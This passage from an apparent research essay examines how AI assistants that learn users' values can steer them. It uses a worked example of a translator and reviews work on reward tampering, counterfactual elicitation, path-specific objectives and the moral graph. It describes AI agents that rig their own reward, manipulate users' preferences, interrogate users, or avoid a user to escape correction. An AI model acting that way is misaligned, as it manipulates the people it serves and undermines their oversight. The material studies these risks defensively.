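- X says, "If I were poor, I'd ask my personal accountant for the best plan."

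Armstrong dismisses the third because it gets the facts of poverty wrong. The second is X's real current preference, but X would drop it after becoming poor and might then resent having to live by it. X doesn't have the first preference and may never have it. It also depends on how X became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each lead to different preferences. An AI might be able to choose among these ways of becoming poor.

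Ruth may predict that after a year of early starts she would never miss her free afternoons. If she would in fact miss them badly, the assistant has to choose between her forecast and the view of a future Ruth it would help create. Armstrong hopes that a good way of combining preferences would give acceptable results with either choice. If the result for a distant situation is still ambiguous, he suggests that this may be a reason to avoid the situation. The assistant could do so by changing a few weeks of Ruth's calendar instead of her whole way of working.

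### What one hypothetical question can do

Actually asking Ruth all these questions could change her answers. In *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001) report several experiments in which a purely hypothetical question substantially biased what people did next. Thinking about the question more deeply made the effect larger, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the decision. Interviews with some participants suggested that they were unaware of the influence, which would make it hard to resist.

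Political campaigns use hypothetical questions in push polls, which spread a rumor in the form of a survey. *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware*, a 2011 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, describes the most notorious case, in which a poll spread a rumor about John McCain without asserting anything that someone would have to defend. During the 2000 Republican primaries, it asked South Carolina voters whether they would vote for him if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child.

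*Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012) found similar effects on voting, legal judgments and consumer behavior. The effects were stronger when people thought more about the question or when consistency mattered more, and weaker after a delay or when people were aware of the influence. According to Medical News Today, participants in one mock legal case seemed able to correct for the damaging suggestion and were less likely to find the defendant guilty. Shiv, who worked on both papers, concluded that people can correct their bias once they know about the effect. This is more hopeful than the 2001 interviews, but it depends on people noticing that a question might influence them.

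None of these experiments asked people to judge their own desires. Their questions also carried a suggestion, though not always a damaging one, and a fair elicitor would try to avoid making suggestions. But a one-step hypothetical often has the same form: "If you learned that clients complained about your late starts, would you want to stop?" Hearing this, Ruth might start to suspect that clients do complain. If thinking harder about a relevant question makes the effect larger, a conscientious person who takes questions about her life seriously may be especially susceptible to it.

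A question that the assistant only simulates cannot change how Ruth answers later ones. Each imagined question starts from the same Ruth, who has heard none of the others, while the real Ruth goes on with her work. When the assistant really asks her a question, she answers the next one having already thought about complaints. Armstrong estimates that in practice an AI could ask about the violin once or perhaps twice before the person's attitude changed and tainted further answers.

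A commenter on his post wondered whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since people usually expect an opinion to improve with thought. The experiments on repeated reflection support neither view in general. But an answer that follows a hidden suggestion is tainted by it, and more thought may make this worse.

Simulating someone's answer does not remove the question's influence on it. A simulated Ruth who hears about complaining clients will react to the suggestion just as the real Ruth would, and the assistant will add that reaction to its estimate. The assistant still has to include neutral versions of the question and decide how much weight to give the loaded ones.

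Simulation also needs an accurate model of Ruth, and the assistant can check its predictions against only one or two real answers. Armstrong suggests using patterns from the person's other judgments. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth once, in the evening, with the manual as its example, and she gives +6. It has noticed that she is also harsher on herself about money and exercise in the evening, by about two points compared with her daily average, and that examples involving dread add about four points. Subtracting both gives zero, the same as the average of the table. The correction depends on the assumption that Ruth judges her working habits the way she judges everything else. An error in that assumption would be hard to find, because testing it would take more questions.

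### Whether reading the brain would help

An assistant with a detailed enough scan of Ruth's brain might seem not to need questions, because it could look up her view of her delays without any wording to bias her. The scan would also help distinguish people who behave alike but have opposite goals, since their mental models can differ. The most worked-out design of this type is MetaEthical.AI, which June Ku wrote as open-source code and introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. The AI first finds the decision algorithm that best explains how a brain works, including the standards the person uses to decide what to value. It then works out what those standards imply.

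Even this design needs prompts because, according to Ku, the code identifies a person's decision algorithm and rational values by looking at the brain's "responses to all possible inputs". Ku had once tried to extract the person's standards from the brain and apply them directly. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the brain now seems too messy for that, so the AI has to simulate many ways the person's thinking could continue and combine the results. Each simulation must take place in particular circumstances, and Ku acknowledges that these bring their own influences.

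Armstrong's point about inactive preferences explains why. A scan of Ruth while she translates a leaflet would show the memories and connections she could use to judge her delays. It might not contain the judgment itself, because her conclusion depends on which memories come to mind, and something has to prompt them. The AI could run that process on a copy of her brain and leave the real Ruth undisturbed, but it would still have to choose whether to start the copy on the contract or the manual.

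Ku tries to filter out the influence of the circumstances. The design weights each simulated continuation by how well it satisfies the person's own higher-order standards, how far it remains the same agent, and how likely it is. A change in values counts as a distortion unless it comes from satisfying those standards. Changes caused by noise, bias or mere association are therefore distortions. One reader objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answers that the distinction depends on the person's own standards. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku adds that a scaled-down version could make its best guess from other data about people instead of direct access to their brains, but would still need an accurate concept of what it was approximating.

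Ruth's own standards may not determine whether dread should count for more than a free afternoon. If they don't, then the copy that excuses her delays after thinking of the contract and the copy that condemns them after thinking of the manual have both changed through association. Both changes are distortions by Ku's definition, and if they are discounted equally, the copies remain tied. Likelihood is the only weight left, so her values would depend on which prompt she was more likely to meet, and an assistant that talks to her every day has a good deal of control over that.

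## Counterfactual answers and fixed data as safeguards

An assistant that talks to Ruth every day influences which prompts she sees, but it cannot change what she did before she installed it. This is the appeal of Armstrong's early suggestion, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, that an AI learn only from the past year's behavior. The AI then tries to work out what the person's reward function was, which may differ from what it is now.

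### What a closed record leaves out

Suppose the assistant starts work on January 1 and learns only from the previous year's calendar, emails and messages. Nothing it asks in February can alter those records, so it has no reason to prefer a question about late nights to one about the medical manual. Armstrong points out that people reveal some of their meta-preferences in what they say. In a message from May, for example, Ruth may have told a friend that she was sick of starting jobs late. The assistant needs remarks like this because it can't tell from her hours alone which of the two habits is the mistake.

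It may not find many, because people seldom write down which of their habits they approve of. If Ruth never mentioned her delays, the assistant has almost no evidence to work from. It has the same problem with any question that didn't come up last year. If a client offers her a permanent job in March, the old emails may not show whether she would want it. And if she reads a book about sleep in June and changes her mind about late nights, the assistant will keep acting on her views from the year before.

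If developers tried to fix this by having the assistant always learn from the latest twelve months, they would lose the protection, which depends on closing the record on a fixed date. By the following January, the assistant would have been running her calendar for all twelve of those months.

Even a closed record is protected only against this assistant's future actions. Ruth may have spent the previous year with a calendar app that praised her for planning ahead, or let a writing assistant draft her emails. If an earlier version of the same product led her to expect less of her days, the new version has a user who is easier to satisfy, even though it did nothing to change her.

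Adding what Ruth would have endorsed that year if asked would fill some gaps. But as Armstrong saw, it would also let the assistant steer her again by choosing the questions. To prevent that, someone else has to choose them beforehand.

### The answer under a fixed procedure

Armstrong and colleagues explain how this could work with a reward function in an envelope. They compare three instructions to an AI:

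- Maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now.
- Maximize the reward that would have been there an hour from now if nobody had turned you on.

The first instruction corresponds to the closed record. The second is easy to rig, because the AI can write its own reward and put it in the envelope. Under the third, the AI can still do that, but it can't learn from its own note what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The third is counterfactual elicitation, which uses the answer a person would have given under a fixed procedure instead of the answer they give after the AI has acted.

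To apply it, the designers choose a default policy π, which specifies what the AI would have done, including whom it would have asked and how. Let ρ be the original way of learning from answers, *h* a complete record of actions and observations, and μ the environment. The new process gives reward function R the probability

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

For every record that the default policy could produce, the formula multiplies the chance of getting that record by the probability that the original process would then have given to R, and adds up the results. The AI's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side. The AI can use its actions to find out which environment it is in, but the answer in any given environment is already fixed, so the process is uninfluenceable.

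For the child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask, the table gives the correct career under three default policies.

| What the parents would say | Default: ask mother | Default: ask father | Default: toss a coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | Banker | Banker | Banker |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Half each |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | Doctor | Banker | Half each |
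| Both "doctor" | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The second and third rows originally had no consistent entry because the correct career depended on which parent the child actually asked. Once the designers pick a column, every row has a consistent entry. If the default is to ask the mother, the child can still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would say. It is perfect evidence if the parents always agree, and useless if their answers are unrelated.

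The repaired agents in the grid experiment described earlier used this method. Their default policy was to take three steps east to the mother and then end the episode, so the correct career was whichever one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues trained each kind of agent 1,000 times in each situation. The table compares the score the ordinary agent expected, the score it earned by the mother's standard, and the repaired agent's score.

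| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, own reckoning | Ordinary agent, mother's standard | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second and third rows, the ordinary agent's estimate of its own score is higher than the score the repaired agent gets. A developer who compared the two using the agents' own estimates would wrongly keep the ordinary one.

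The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers made her the default. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent in the third row would have been right to ask him and would have earned its full 5.2. The experiment shows that a repaired agent pursues the default answer without wasting moves or avoiding questions, but not whether the default is a good one.

The designers of Ruth's assistant might choose a default in which an assistant that otherwise does nothing would send her one email, with a fixed wording, on the first Monday of every quarter. The real assistant predicts how she would reply to that email and acts on the prediction. It may know that she would call her long hours the mistake if it reminded her of April, but it gains nothing by reminding her. The imagined email can also cover matters missing from last year's records, such as the permanent job. Her reply would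 reflect the book about sleep if she would have read it anyway.

### Changes of mind that the method ignores

Ruth's views may also change because of the assistant. Suppose it closes her calendar at six, and by autumn she finds that she misses the quiet hours after nine. She tells it to open the evenings again. In the imagined world nobody closed her calendar, so the other Ruth never learned this and her email doesn't mention it, and the assistant keeps closing the real Ruth's calendar.

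Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent of this kind may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. To protect Ruth from being talked into a view, the method discounts every view that depends on what the assistant did, including those she reached by living with its decisions.

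The analysis uses diagrams of cause and effect. An agent can have a reason to change something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The counterfactual design calculates the reward by applying the reward function from the imagined world to what happens in the real one. The agent's only remaining reason to influence the user's real feedback is to make it more informative about the imagined feedback.

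An incentive to gather information can still cause problems. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to find out more about their preferences. If Ruth's assistant was unsure what her email would have said, it might question her every evening. The questioning could change Ruth even though her replies could not change the assistant's goal.

They also examine direct learning, in which the AI treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. An assistant built like this could listen to Ruth in the autumn. But it needs a rule for how much each remark should count, and the designers have to supply that rule because nobody observes the hidden reward function, so the AI can't learn the rule from data. They might assume that people behave roughly rationally, but that assumption doesn't describe feedback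 the AI has tampered with. Direct learning also assumes that the user has an intended reward function to discover, while counterfactual elicitation needs only a fact about what Ruth would say, which can exist even if she has no settled view.

Another design would let people override the learning process when it goes wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent starts with a faulty goal that rewards rocks, and the user corrects the goal if the agent passes by. An agent that takes into account how a new goal would change its later actions will avoid the user and gather rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always have its current goal has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its goal and it gathers diamonds. Designers could make an AI similarly indifferent to changes in how it learns. Ruth could then switch off the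 counterfactual method when it led the assistant to ignore her, and have the assistant follow the goal she gives it.

Their results for the counterfactual design assume, among other things, that the AI's stored goal affects the world only through the AI's own actions. Ruth's assistant would break this assumption by showing her its summary of her values. People in the choice-blindness experiments moved towards false records of their own answers, so a displayed summary can change the person it describes. Hiding the summary would restore the assumption, but would also prevent Ruth from correcting the summary.

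### Removing the reward for changing her mind

Counterfactual elicitation holds the assistant's goal fixed, but if that goal is to raise Ruth's daily ratings, the assistant can still meet it by lowering her standards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) deal with this case in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by changing which effects of an action earn a reward.

They call part of the world delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples. Designers who can't say which preferences a person ought to have may still be able to stop the AI from profiting by changing them. The AI scores each action *a* by

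the reward it would get if everything else responded to *a*, while the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action.

Suppose the assistant can either tell Ruth that good translators work best under pressure, or move a phone call to give her a free morning. The remark doesn't improve her schedule, but it relaxes her standards, which adds four points to her ratings. Moving the call adds two points because her day goes better. Ordinary training therefore favors the remark. A path-specific objective judges the results by the standards Ruth would have had if the assistant had done nothing, so the remark scores zero and the assistant moves the call.

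This removes the assistant's reason to change Ruth's standards, but doesn't give it a reason to avoid changing them. If free mornings gradually make her fonder of putting work off, the objective doesn't count that change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part, here Ruth's standards, to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it.

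They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Ruth's view of her delays may be less stable. If it shifts by accident with the order of the questions, as opinions about communist reporters did, removing the motive to change it removes only part of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues say that one example of ordinary behavior with bad results is enough to show that a system is unstable, but that proving a system is stable remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues say their simulated recommender system already suggests that many real settings are unstable.

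Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI rewarded only for acting at random. It has no motive to influence anybody, but its random actions may still change people in ways that inaction would not. They therefore count accidental effects when judging whether an objective leads to influence. By this standard, an assistant that picked Ruth's questions at random would still influence her, even though it had no motive to do so.

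Path-specific scores are also hard to measure. The assistant needs to know how Ruth would rate the schedule that followed its remark if the remark had not affected her standards. An experiment can estimate this over a single step. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments generally can't do so over longer periods, so the designers have to rely on a causal model of how her schedule and her standards affect each other.

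### Four ways to judge a changing person

These designs all have to say whose standards count if the person may change. Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are natural remedies for steering:

- Initial preferences: the person as they were at the start judges everything that happens.
- Preferences under inaction: each step is judged by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing.
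- No departure from the baseline: the AI serves the person's preferences at each moment, but only in ways that leave those preferences to develop exactly as they would have under inaction.
- Agreement of every reachable self: the AI acts only if every version of the person that it could bring about would find the outcome at least as good as inaction.

The second remedy is similar to Farquhar's path-specific objectives in that both take their judges from the inaction baseline. The third remedy instead uses that baseline to limit what the AI may do.

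The man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life shows why it isn't enough to hold fixed the preferences used to judge the outcome. Under his initial preferences, the AI's best action is to push him into poetry. The second remedy gives the same result, because if the AI had done nothing, he would have kept both his ambition and his ordinary life. In the model, the unhappy poet rates his life at −10 at every step, but neither remedy counts his rating. The AI has no incentive to change the preferences used for judging, but it still changes the man because satisfying those preferences requires it.

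The table shows what each remedy recommends in four of the paper's examples. In one, the AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad about afterwards. In the last example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. If a remedy allows several equally good policies, Carroll and colleagues report the one that looks worst.

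| Remedy | Bob | The poet | Diana | The man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone | Make him anxious |
| Preferences under inaction | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone | Make him anxious |
| No departure from the baseline | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |
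| Agreement of every reachable self | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Make him anxious |

The first remedy protects Bob in this way only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, an AI following his initial preferences would keep showing them to him, and would try to convert him again if he lost interest. Asking him again every year might not help, because if the AI had kept him in this state, he would say that he wants to stay in it.

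None of the remedies in the table gets Diana off the couch. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so an objective based only on those numbers can't help her without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat the two cases differently, someone has to decide that being energetic is a better standpoint than being tired, and that being a conspiracy theorist is not a better one than Bob's own.

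The third remedy is the strictest. It would forbid Ruth's assistant from altering how her views would otherwise have developed, which might rule out any serious conversation about her habits. It might even rule out closing the calendar at six, since she would learn something from her free evenings. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this requirement.

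The fourth allows influence if nobody loses by it. Formally, a policy π is acceptable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable cognitive state θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of the person in that state. From the acceptable policies, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any of these selves without making another worse off. The anxious drinker qualifies, even though he ends up worrying about a target he always misses. Carroll and colleagues call this case hard to assess.

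The rule also gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could bring about. A more persuasive AI could bring about more versions, so the rule might let it do less. Suppose the assistant could convince Ruth that no machine should ever touch her calendar. Even if it never did, the version of Ruth who believed this would still count, and she would object to every useful change.

### Choosing the default

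Three of the four remedies refer to inaction, and counterfactual elicitation needs a default policy, but neither is easy to define. A recommender system has to show its users something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For Ruth, inaction could mean an assistant that stays silent, no assistant at all, or the rival product she would have bought instead. The rival might also influence her, and the baseline would then include that influence. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

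If the default includes asking questions, those questions also have a wording and an order. The assistant can't exploit them, but the designers may determine the other Ruth's answer by choosing whether the imagined email mentions the medical manual or a late night in April. A company that expected shorter hours to be easier to deliver could rig the result before the assistant ran, and under the formula the assistant would then have no way to change it.

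The designers could have the default choose between the two emails at random. If each email would lead Ruth to a different answer, the formula gives each goal a probability of one half. But shorter hours are worth 10 to the assistant and earlier starts are worth 1, as in the earlier example. Half of 10 is more than half of 1, so if the assistant can pursue only one goal, it closes her calendar at six. The ordinary agent in the grid took the money for the same reason when it avoided asking its parents. Random wording therefore helps only if the designers first put the two goals on a comparable scale, which requires another judgment about how much each matters.

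The machine also needs definitions of everything in the procedure, including "asking" and "parent" in the career example. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. In Ruth's case, the designers would have to say whether a reply counts as hers if a writing assistant drafted it and she pressed send. If the definition is loose, the machine may predict a reply that fits it but has little to do with what she thinks.

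Nobody can compare the predicted reply with a real one, because the imagined email never arrives. Everitt and colleagues argue that an AI can learn to estimate what would happen in an imagined world if the same causes operate there as in the real one. This is most plausible in the first few weeks, when the real and imagined Ruths are still much alike. After two years of early starts, all the assistant's recent evidence comes from a woman whose working life it has rearranged. It has to infer from that evidence what she would say if those two years had gone differently.

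Errors in the prediction can also bring back the incentive to steer. The proof that the process is uninfluenceable assumes that the AI interprets its evidence correctly. Suppose the assistant's predictor gives too much weight to Ruth's complaints about late nights when she makes them in the evening. If the assistant does better when the predicted answer is that her long hours are the mistake, it would gain by talking to her in the evening, even though the true counterfactual answer stays the same.

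The designers could avoid the prediction by actually sending the email once, before the assistant starts work. Nothing the assistant did later could change Ruth's reply. But they would again have a closed record, with a direct answer to one question in one wording. They couldn't tell from that reply alone whether another wording would have produced the opposite answer.

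## Testing an elicitation for steering

The designers could measure how much the wording of the email matters by randomly assigning translators to different versions and comparing the groups' replies, if they had several hundred. The same method would work on any system that asks people about their values. Several such systems exist, but their developers have mostly checked whether people were satisfied with the result, and people can be satisfied with a view they got from the system.

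### The moral graph

The best-known case is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). A chatbot helped people state a value, and other people then judged which of two values was wiser. Their judgments formed a moral graph, a network with arrows from each value to any value that most voters considered wiser in a given context. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. It involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and used GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

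The researchers define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing and considers worth attending to for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value. They call one value wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because it clarifies what mattered about the other. This comparison is a higher-order judgment, although the voters made it about fictional people.

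The procedure had six steps:

1. Participants picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT, and said what it should consider when answering. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who refused to do homework, and one from someone asking about the weapons of the January 6 rioters.
2. The chatbot asked what participants paid attention to in similar choices. If they answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good the rule protected, or ask for a story from their own life.
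3. GPT-4 turned the conversation into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to.
4. The software looked for an existing card that seemed to express the same value. If it found one, participants saw that card and said how well it represented them.
5. Participants read three stories by GPT-4, each about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. A majority of yes votes created an arrow.
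6. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, ranked the values. A value gained more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating an obscure one.

The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 95% said the card the software had matched them with represented them well. Participants also saw where their value stood in the graph, between one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. An appendix describes the same 89% as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone who loses a vote can think it was fair and still disagree with the result.

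### Where steering could enter

The interview could change what people say they value. In one published transcript, a participant began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision, the participant recalled a pregnancy scare in college, when they would have chosen an abortion. They said they had since matured in their faith and changed their mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot replied that they seemed to value maturing, reflecting and changing perspective, which praised the process of reaching a new view, although the participant had described arriving at a firm rule.

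This participant's card ended up in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith. Klingefjord and colleagues think the interview uncovered a value beneath an ideological slogan. Someone who believes the rule binds everyone, whatever their personal relationship with faith, might say the chatbot had replaced their view. We can't tell from the survey which reading is right, because a participant could feel well represented in either case.

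The matched card is a summary that participants are asked to confirm, much like the assistant's summary of Ruth's views. The 95% approval is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have approved of a card that didn't fit. The researchers could have found out by showing some participants a card with a different value.

The stories are the easiest place to slant the result. GPT-4 first identified what two values were "really about", then what the second clarified about the first, and wrote a story designed to make moving from the first to the second look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. To find out, they could show half the voters a story in which someone moves from value A to value B, and the other half an equally good story in which someone moves from B to A. If most voters in both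 groups said the person had become wiser, they would be responding to the story rather than comparing the values.

The graph contained only one small set of circular judgments, which suggests that the voters had a consistent view of which values were wiser. But if GPT-4 wrote most of its stories in only one direction for each pair, some of that consistency could have come from GPT-4 rather than the voters.

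PageRank could then spread the effect of a slanted story. If the story persuades voters that D is wiser than A, D also benefits from every vote that A won against other values. The researchers see this property as a strength because it can raise the ranking of values that reflect expertise. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more votes came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question, and the algorithm would promote a value in the same way if its support came from more persuasive stories.

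### Later systems and the AI mediator

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call the moral graph a leading example of "thick models of value", which build in assumptions about what a value is and how values support one another. They warn that a long dialogue with an AI makes it hard to separate preferences people would have reported themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. They direct this warning at systems that record values as free text, and hope that a stricter format will filter out slogans and passing wants. But a values card is also a suggestion from an AI that a person accepts, and a strict format doesn't show whether its contents came from the person or the AI. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

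Two of their co-authors, Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, had earlier helped to build an AI mediator for groups that disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024, describes how it worked. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a social or political issue, and the AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. The members criticized the draft, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their positions afterwards, and views within the groups moved closer together.

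Members may have moved this way because they learned from one another's reasons, gave way to the majority, or adopted the AI's phrasing as their own view. A researcher could separate the last cause from the others by giving two mediators the same opinions and instructing each to lean towards a different side of the group. If people's final positions followed the mediator's lean, the mediator would be steering them. The issues were about public policy, so the results concern ordinary opinions.

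Steering could matter more if such tools begin to act for people. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that use moral graphs to negotiate for citizens faster than anyone could poll them. A steered value would then affect decisions the person never saw.

*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study with the kind of control that the matched cards lacked. Its 20 participants rated responses from four versions of an AI before learning which was which. One version imitated them using their chat history, another imitated them using a values questionnaire, a third imitated a person with the opposite values, and the fourth was random. Participants also compared unlabelled charts of their values, including reversed ones. If people rate the opposite version nearly as highly as one meant to match them, their approval of the matching version is little evidence that it is accurate. Decoys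 may themselves change participants' views, since people in the choice-blindness experiments moved towards false reports they had accepted. A researcher should therefore reveal the decoys promptly and check the participants' views again.

### How much answers change without steering

If Ruth approves of her delays on Monday and disowns them on Thursday, the assistant may not have caused the change. A test for steering therefore has to account for how often people change their answers without being steered.

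*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies in which people decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. On controversial cases, they changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

Those studies had fewer than 50 participants. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a later paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, analyzed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognize. Seven of the eight features favored one patient in the easiest of the six, while four favored each patient in the hardest.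 On average, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

These rates understate how often two interviews would disagree. Suppose someone gives an unusual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers will differ if exactly one is unusual, which happens in

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of cases. If the average of 20% instead comes from a mixture of people who never waver and people who answer at random, the figure is 20%. So on the hardest comparisons, somewhere between a fifth and a third of people might give a different answer the second time, even if nobody had tried to change their minds.

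Not all of this is noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. They might have been tired and taking shortcuts, or have worked out what they cared about. The choices alone don't show which, and the researchers conclude that future studies need to collect people's reasons as well. Whether the assistant should follow Ruth's later answer or ignore it would depend on which explanation was true of her.

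All of these questions were about patients, and none asked people which of their own desires they approve of. Ruth's judgment of her delays might be less stable because she has never made up her mind about them, or more stable because she knows her own work better than she knows a hypothetical patient.

### Two elicitors with opposite aims

Suppose the developers of Ruth's assistant want to know whether it can steer people like her. They could train two copies of it. One scores better when people endorse their habit of starting late, and the other when people disown it. The test would go as follows:

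1. The developers fix the final question and the rule for recording answers before anyone is interviewed.
2. They assign several hundred translators at random to one of the two copies, or to a neutral elicitor with no stake in the answer. The order of the examples and the wording of the earlier questions also vary at random within each group.
3. Each elicitor holds its conversation and the translators answer the final question.
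4. Half of each group then hears the best accurate case for both sides, and everyone answers again.
5. A few weeks later, a human interviewer who doesn't know which elicitor each person met asks once more.

The neutral elicitor also interviews its own group a second time, to measure how much answers change when the aim stays the same. Randomizing the order and wording shows how much the answers depend on incidental details of presentation, and comparing the two copies shows how much they depend on the copies' aims.

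The following numbers are invented. Each group has 200 people. With the first copy, 70% endorse their late starts, and with the second, 45% do. With the neutral elicitor, 54% do at the first interview and 62% at the second, a rise of 8 points. Between the two interviews, 24 people began to endorse the habit and 8 stopped, so 16% changed their answers, and most of the changes toward endorsement were not offset by changes away from it.

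The gap between the two copies is 25 points, about three times the change between the neutral interviews. Some of it could be due to chance in how people were assigned to groups, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 34 points, and even the lower end is twice the neutral change. With only 20 people in each group, the interval would run from about −5 to 55. Because that range includes zero, the same percentages would not show that the copies differ in their effect.

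The developers would do better to use the 8 points to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter than to subtract them and report 17 points of steering. The two copies interviewed their groups over the same period, so any general shift in opinion should have affected both groups and largely canceled out.

The first neutral interview helps show which copy did the steering. The first copy's 70% is 16 points above the neutral result, which is more than chance would easily produce. The second copy's 45% is 9 points below it, which might be due to chance. The neutral elicitor also had to choose its words, so none of these percentages is the true level of endorsement.

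The developers also can't tell from the gap how many people the copies influenced. At least 25% of the translators would have answered the two copies differently, but the share could be as high as 85%, if 55% would have endorsed the habit only with the first copy and 30% only with the second. Some of those differences would be ordinary wavering. Because the developers can't tell which translators would have answered differently, they would learn that their method can steer people but not whether it has steered Ruth.

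The later stages help explain the gap. If it nearly closes once people hear both sides, each copy had probably been leaving out considerations that mattered to those people. If it doesn't close until the human interview, an assistant that had acted on the first answers would have rearranged people's work to fit views they held only briefly. If it remains after both stages, the copies changed people's views more durably. That change could still have come from a true and important fact that one copy mentioned, so the developers would need to read the conversations.

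### How much influence to allow

Once developers can measure influence, they have to decide how much is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI cannot avoid shaping preferences, and that even asking about a preference affects it. They propose treating alignment as the problem of governing how preferences change over time. Their model distinguishes the AI's actions from how the interaction presents information, frames options and asks questions. Both can change the person's preferences and beliefs.

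They place five constraints on the AI:

- It should limit conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back.
- It should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make factual errors behind those preferences worse.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

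The third constraint is the closest to a test for steering. Let θ be the person's preferences, π the AI's policy and π₀ a baseline policy chosen for comparison. The influence at time *t* is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E is the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. The AI may not exceed a limit on Δ at any step, or a limit on the total over time. The baseline may be minimal intervention, or in education it may be a human tutor.

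With the neutral elicitor as the baseline and *d* as the difference in endorsement, the first copy's influence at the first interview would be 16 points. A human interviewer as the baseline might give a different figure. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the baseline and the limits open. They describe their formalism as a starting point and have not tested it in an experiment.

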